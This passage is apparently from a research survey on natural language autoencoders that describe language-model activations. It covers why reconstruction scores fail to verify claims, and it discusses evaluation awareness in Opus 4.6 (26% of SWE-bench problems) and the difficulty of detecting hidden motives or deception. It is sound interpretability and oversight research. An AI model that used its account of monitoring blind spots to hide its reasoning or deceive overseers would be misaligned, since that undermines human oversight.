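The summaries an NLA starts from also affect how plausible its descriptions are. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which NLAs with different initialisations reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their descriptions differed in plausibility. With the normal initialisation, plausibility fell during training. Reconstruction accuracy therefore can't explain why some descriptions were more plausible than others.

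#### Why training doesn't remove them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, which suggests that training may favour true claims. But deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. A related false claim can still help, since naming the wrong king from the right dynasty moves the reconstruction in roughly the right direction. Both trends were noisy, so reconstruction error is a poor test of whether any single claim is true.

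Lek and colleagues identify another weakness in the squared error. When activations and predictions both have length 1, the smallest error that any reconstructor can reach for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert ,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that lead to $z$. Suppose there are only four possible activations, pointing north, south, east and west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half of them. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

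The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the text "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to choose east. On the three models, 61 to 73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84% for the ordinary method, and the descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, so a better reward seems to be only part of the solution.

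### Identifying an activation without describing it

All these error rates are for claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. People most want an NLA to describe the model's reasoning, such as whether it suspects a test or plans to deceive. The error rate for claims about reasoning could be higher or lower.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction cannot settle such claims even in principle. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text that picks out the right one, even if the text is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If the second adds nothing, deleting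 it leaves the score unchanged. If it does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on where it moves the vector, and a false claim that moves the vector to the same place would score just as well.

They compare reconstruction with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in finding the answer, the swap should not have changed it. Reconstruction provides no such test of what an internal state does.

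The steering experiments bear on this argument because editing the descriptions changed what Opus 4.6 wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the activation and the output, but not that the activation must be a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, could respond to the same edit in the same way. They make the same point about tests of whether a model realises that it is under evaluation. Anthropic found signs of this in NLA text on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in under 1% of real conversations. The measure also fell or stayed level when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. A state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would behave in the same way, whether or not the model draws any conclusion from it.

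The argument shows only that the score can't verify a claim about a state's role, not that such claims are usually false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend treating these claims as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld answer that for hidden motives and deception in a real model, there may be no other means. They want published descriptions to separate the part that identifies an activation from the part about its role, and to report the error rate on checkable claims as a warning about the rest. They also propose testing a sample of the claims about roles by steering. Researchers would edit a claim, see whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, check whether the model then behaves as the edited claim predicts.

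Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the closest thing to a large test of such claims. They built a pipeline, CHIVE, that finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and changes the prompt to discover its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. An agent that saw the original conversation then had to predict whether a given change would alter the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or SAE features did not improve its predictions for either of the two target models.

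The NLA text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Audits of specially trained models are easier because the hidden word or motive isn't in the prompt, so it stands out. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and the agent needs to connect it to the behaviour.

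### Training the target model instead

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how far reconstruction depends on individual claims, and then tried a remedy. The test changes one claim in a description to a false alternative and measures the drop in the reconstruction score,

$$\Delta(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}),$$

where $\tilde r$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ changed. A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. Descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84, but only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive: in a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing barely affected the score, while masking the content words ruined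 it, so the general gist of the description seems to do most of the work.

Dingeto also built a small artificial setting in which templates generate every text, so the true content of each activation is known. In this setting, private codes did appear in all five runs with standard training. The reconstructor came to depend on words that were false, such as a wrong object in a story. A second reconstructor, which had never seen the first verbaliser's texts, hardly responded to those words, though it still responded to the true ones. The French translation test could easily miss such a code, because the translated text would still name the wrong object.

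Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims did not help. It learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised its reward without making more claims grounded. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During the target's training, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from one of its layers, and their error joins the usual language-modelling loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}} .$$

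This pushes the model to keep those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. In the artificial setting, the text from new verbalisers then gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. Dingeto repeated the experiment with Pythia-160M, where the chosen facts were whether certain words had occurred in the recent text. The classifiers in this table are new and were not used to train the target.

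| | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the verbaliser's stated words that were in the text | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Share of the words in the text that it stated | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Classifier ranks true claims above false ones (AUC) | 0.823 | 0.965 |
| The same, with false claims chosen to fool the reconstructor | 0.508 | 0.952 |

The increase in language-modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero when the chosen set had 64 words, but noticeable with 512. The verbaliser improved a lot but was still wrong more often than right. The classifier is much more reliable, and remains so when a description is edited to include a false word while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. Such edits removed about 87% of the score penalty a false word normally brings, which is a good reason not to use the reconstruction score as a measure of truth.

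RECAP covers only facts that researchers choose in advance, and they can't add it to a finished model without further training. For words outside the chosen set, the classifier did no better than under ordinary training. RECAP also doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. When Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activations, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so a classifier can confirm that a word is present in an activation even when the model makes almost no use of it.
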